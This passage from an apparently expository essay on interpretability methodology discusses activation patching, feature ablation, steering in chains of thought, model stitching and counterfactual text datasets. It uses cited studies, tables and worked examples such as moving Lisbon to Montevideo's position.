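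This is useful evidence against accidental side effects, but the scoring treats the properties as independent. After an edit to the country of Paris, only the answer about the country should change, so an edit scores perfectly if the model then places Paris in Japan but still in Europe. In the travel paragraph, changing the city's position should also change the weather and the flight time. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks by changing individual properties without changing where the model represents the city as being.

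### Stories that stop making sense

Activation patching needs a second text that differs from the first in a single fact, which is hard to write in prose. Replacing "Lisbon" with a name that has more tokens shifts every later token, so the two texts no longer line up. "Near" and "two hundred miles from" had the same problem. The replacement can also contradict the rest of the paragraph. For example, Ana can't have flown to Montevideo if she left after breakfast and "landed in time for lunch". Instructions to remove a fruit from a box that never held it were contradictory in the same way.

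A contradiction in a story produces a detectable difference in a model's activations. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of stories that were identical except for one passage. In one version, a later sentence contradicts that passage, for example when Mary orders a cheeseburger after the story has established that she is a vegetarian. At the end of that sentence, linear probes distinguished the two versions with about 80% accuracy, even in stories they had not been trained on, though this figure is rough because there were only 50 stories. A patch taken from the contradictory version would also carry this difference, so a changed answer might reflect the contradiction rather than Mary's diet.

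The probes did much worse by the end of the story, and in the smaller models they were not far above chance. The information may have faded, or it may have stayed at the earlier sentence, where attention could still reach it. De Langis and colleagues' data don't show which. A model that can attend to earlier text doesn't need to carry a summary of it forward. Similarly, models seem to work out the contents of the boxes only when asked.

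A question about the travel paragraph can also undo an edit if it names Lisbon again, because the model can retrieve the city's usual location from its weights at the new mention. The experimenter could edit every mention, including the one in the question, but this is close to replacing the word "Lisbon" throughout.

### Stories without characters

Some researchers have nevertheless intervened on freer text. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied how far a text reads as a story. Their score averages three ratings from 1 to 5:

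- Agency: characters act and experience events.
- Event sequencing: the order of events is clear and coherent.
- World building: the setting is vivid enough for a reader to imagine.

They used sparse autoencoders to find features whose activity rose with these ratings, then removed the features while the models wrote. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the three ratings by 1.0 to 1.5 points, while removing the same number of random features lowered them by about 0.1 or less. Two other language models gave the ratings. Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of texts without knowing which text in each pair was written without the story features. They judged that text to be less like a story in 78 of the pairs.

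The researchers then sorted the features by the rating each one tracked best, and removed one group at a time. The table shows the change in the ratings of stories:

| Model and features removed | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, agency | −2.48 | −1.96 | −1.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B, event sequencing | −1.19 | −1.55 | −0.92 |
| Gemma 2 2B, world building | −1.10 | −1.17 | −0.77 |
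| Llama 3.1 8B, agency | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, event sequencing | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, world building | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Removing the agency features lowered the agency rating more than the other ratings, and removing the event features did the same for event sequencing. These effects were only partly selective, because removing the agency features lowered the event-sequencing rating more than removing the event features did. Removing the world-building features had no selective effect, and it lowered the world-building rating less than removing either of the other groups did. A smaller number of features doesn't explain this, because Gemma had 964 world-building features and only 549 event features.

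The ratings are hard to separate in a story. Without its agency features, Llama answered a request for a story about repairing a bicycle with instructions for repairing one. A text without characters has few events to put in order and little setting, so all three ratings fall. The world-building rating measures how vivid the setting is, not whether the story keeps track of where things are, so the missing effect on it isn't evidence that the models lack a representation of the described world.

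There is better evidence that the features matter for stories in particular. Removing all of them lowered both models' accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short English story. The drop was larger than from removing the same number of random features, by 6.4 percentage points in Llama and 9.1 in Gemma. On elementary science questions, removing the chosen features did no more damage than removing random ones. But the random features were not matched by layer or by how much they contribute, so part of the difference may come from removing more active features. By the grades used earlier, the disruption is partly specific to stories.

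### A steering check that failed

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The model chooses the wording, so the experimenter can't fix in advance where each fact appears. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. A probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time. A probe for the model's final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In a different setup, with Qwen3-8B and general knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to decode than the candidate the model was about to name.

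To test for a causal effect, Han and colleagues steered the activations towards another candidate. They had decided in advance to check the method at the point where the model writes its answer, since steering should work there if it works anywhere. It changed none of the 400 answers. The same steering at earlier points changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the edit did affect the model. They declared the experiment uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion. Without the check, a failure to change the answer by steering earlier in the reasoning could have looked like evidence that the answer was already fixed.

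They then tried a stronger edit, replacing the whole activation just before the model named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model named the other candidate next 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random point in the same text. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no edit.

This is strong control over the next name, but an activation recorded just before a name has to contain whatever the model needs to write that name. The stable final answer is harder to interpret because the puzzle and the earlier reasoning were still in the text, so the model could work out the answer again. Han and colleagues hadn't decided in advance how small an effect would count as no effect, and they treat this experiment as exploratory.

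### Represented but misread

Training after pretraining can also affect whether a model uses a representation. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models, which have only been pretrained on text, with their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. He used a score called d′ to measure how well probes and the models' answers separate two classes. A d′ of 0 means no separation, and a negative value means the model leans towards the wrong class.

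In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model, but the models' answers were often near chance or reversed. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average. In a second task, the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, a probe separated true from false statements perfectly, but the model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations, the d′ of its answers rose to 4.54, the highest value the test allowed.

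An experimenter who studied only the base model might have concluded that the model doesn't use the truth of these statements, even though it can be decoded. But further training made the model's answers follow that truth. A null result therefore applies only to the version of the model and the way of asking that were tested.

Laubrock located the change with two kinds of intervention. One of them, stitching, joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, the answers to negated statements were still almost perfect, but when the first 16 came from the base model, they were as bad as before fine-tuning. The change in the weights is therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16.

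Activations were patched from the fine-tuned model into the base model to find which tokens account for the improvement. In Apertus, copying the activations for the tokens after the statement at layer 16 repaired the base model's answers completely, while copying those for the statement had no effect. This fits Laubrock's main conclusion that post-training changes how a model reads out what it represents. But in OLMo 2 7B, copying the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning also changed how that model represents a negated statement.

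The same experiments show that such results can be ambiguous. By layer 16, later tokens already contain information from the statement, so replacing the statement's activations there may be too late. Combined models can also behave unlike either of the models they were made from. When Apertus judged who had written textbook summaries, its base version had a d′ of 0.43 and its fine-tuned version −0.04, but a combination with the first 8 layers from the fine-tuned version had a d′ of −0.50.

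Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 on data that included about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles. The fine-tuned model then distinguished AI-written from human-written news almost perfectly (d′ = 4.28), but in chats it labelled human messages as AI-written more often than it did AI messages (d′ = −0.58). A probe trained on news made the same error on the chats. Features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats, so a direction that seems to represent authorship in one kind of text may instead represent something that correlates with authorship only in that kind of text.

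### Controlled texts

Researchers usually avoid these difficulties by using templates, which fix the question, allow exact scoring and make it easy to vary one property at a time. *SAEBench* also keeps only the cities, people and templates on which the model's answers are most accurate, so errors the model would have made anyway are less likely to be mistaken for failed edits. But the experiment then covers only well-known facts in a few phrasings, so success on "Paris is on the continent of" doesn't show that the model also uses this information when it writes about a holiday.

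*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between templates and free prose. Researchers draw a graph of which properties affect which others. They then change one property, update those that depend on it, and have a language model write the new text with the same background material and author persona. For the travel paragraph, position could determine climate and flight time, and country could determine currency. The second text would then be coherent, and the graph would define what should differ. Toker and colleagues use such pairs of texts to judge explanations of a model's decisions, for example in screening CVs, but the pairs could also supply activations for patching.

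The texts read more naturally than templates, but the consequences are correct only if the graph is correct. An earlier dataset, CEBaB, avoids machine-written text by having people rewrite restaurant reviews. But a person asked to make the food sound worse may also change other things, and no graph records those changes.

Hase and colleagues went further and built a small world with exact answers. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from a database of facts, with known links between them, such as between a person's school and occupation. Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that someone attended a school where 70% of graduates become politicians, and 5% likely that she attended one where 10% do. The probability that she is a politician should then be

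0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.67

They trained a model with 83 million parameters on these sentences and edited its weights. The edited model always gave the new fact, but when the edit should also have changed another fact about the same person, it answered correctly only 1% of the time. The correct answers were defined in this test, so ambiguity doesn't explain the failure. But the model is tiny, was never trained on ordinary prose, and may have memorised each occupation without learning to infer it from the school. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a large pretrained model would respond.

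### Consequences, checks and real activations

Testing consequences also works in pretrained models, and it can show whether an edit moved the city or only made one answer word more likely. But if the flight time stays the same, the model may just be unable to estimate flight times. The experimenter can check this by leaving the model unedited and stating in the prompt that Lisbon lies where Montevideo is. If the model then answers 13 hours, it can make the inference, and the edit should produce the same answer. This check also helps in cases where the right answer is undefined, such as the currency, because the experimenter can compare the edited model's answer with the unedited model's answer to the prompt. The drawback is that few real texts contain such a sentence, and the model may treat it as fiction.

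A positive control is a test in which a working method should succeed, like Han and colleagues' steering at the answer. Choosing it in advance prevents researchers from explaining away a failure afterwards. Han and colleagues also checked their probes by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe still detected the signal at a tenth of its original strength on the main puzzles, but not on a second set, so passing a control on one task doesn't guarantee passing it on another. The added signal may also be nothing like the one the model uses. Controls also require a known right outcome, which leads researchers back to puzzles and short answers.

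The remaining remedy is to build interventions from activations that real text produced. A whole activation copied from another run is a state the model can reach, which isn't guaranteed when a researcher adds a long vector. But the copy also includes everything else that differs between the two texts, and copying only part of the activation can again create an unnatural state, as Grant and colleagues illustrate. Liu and Chen add that nobody knows which edits to a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known answers to check a safeguard against.

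Unusual places can help, such as Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, which is in South America but uses the euro. Patching from Cayenne should lengthen Ana's flight and leave her currency unchanged, while patching from Montevideo should change both. Both donors are real cities, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent a state. But few places like Cayenne exist, and models probably encode less about them than about Lisbon.
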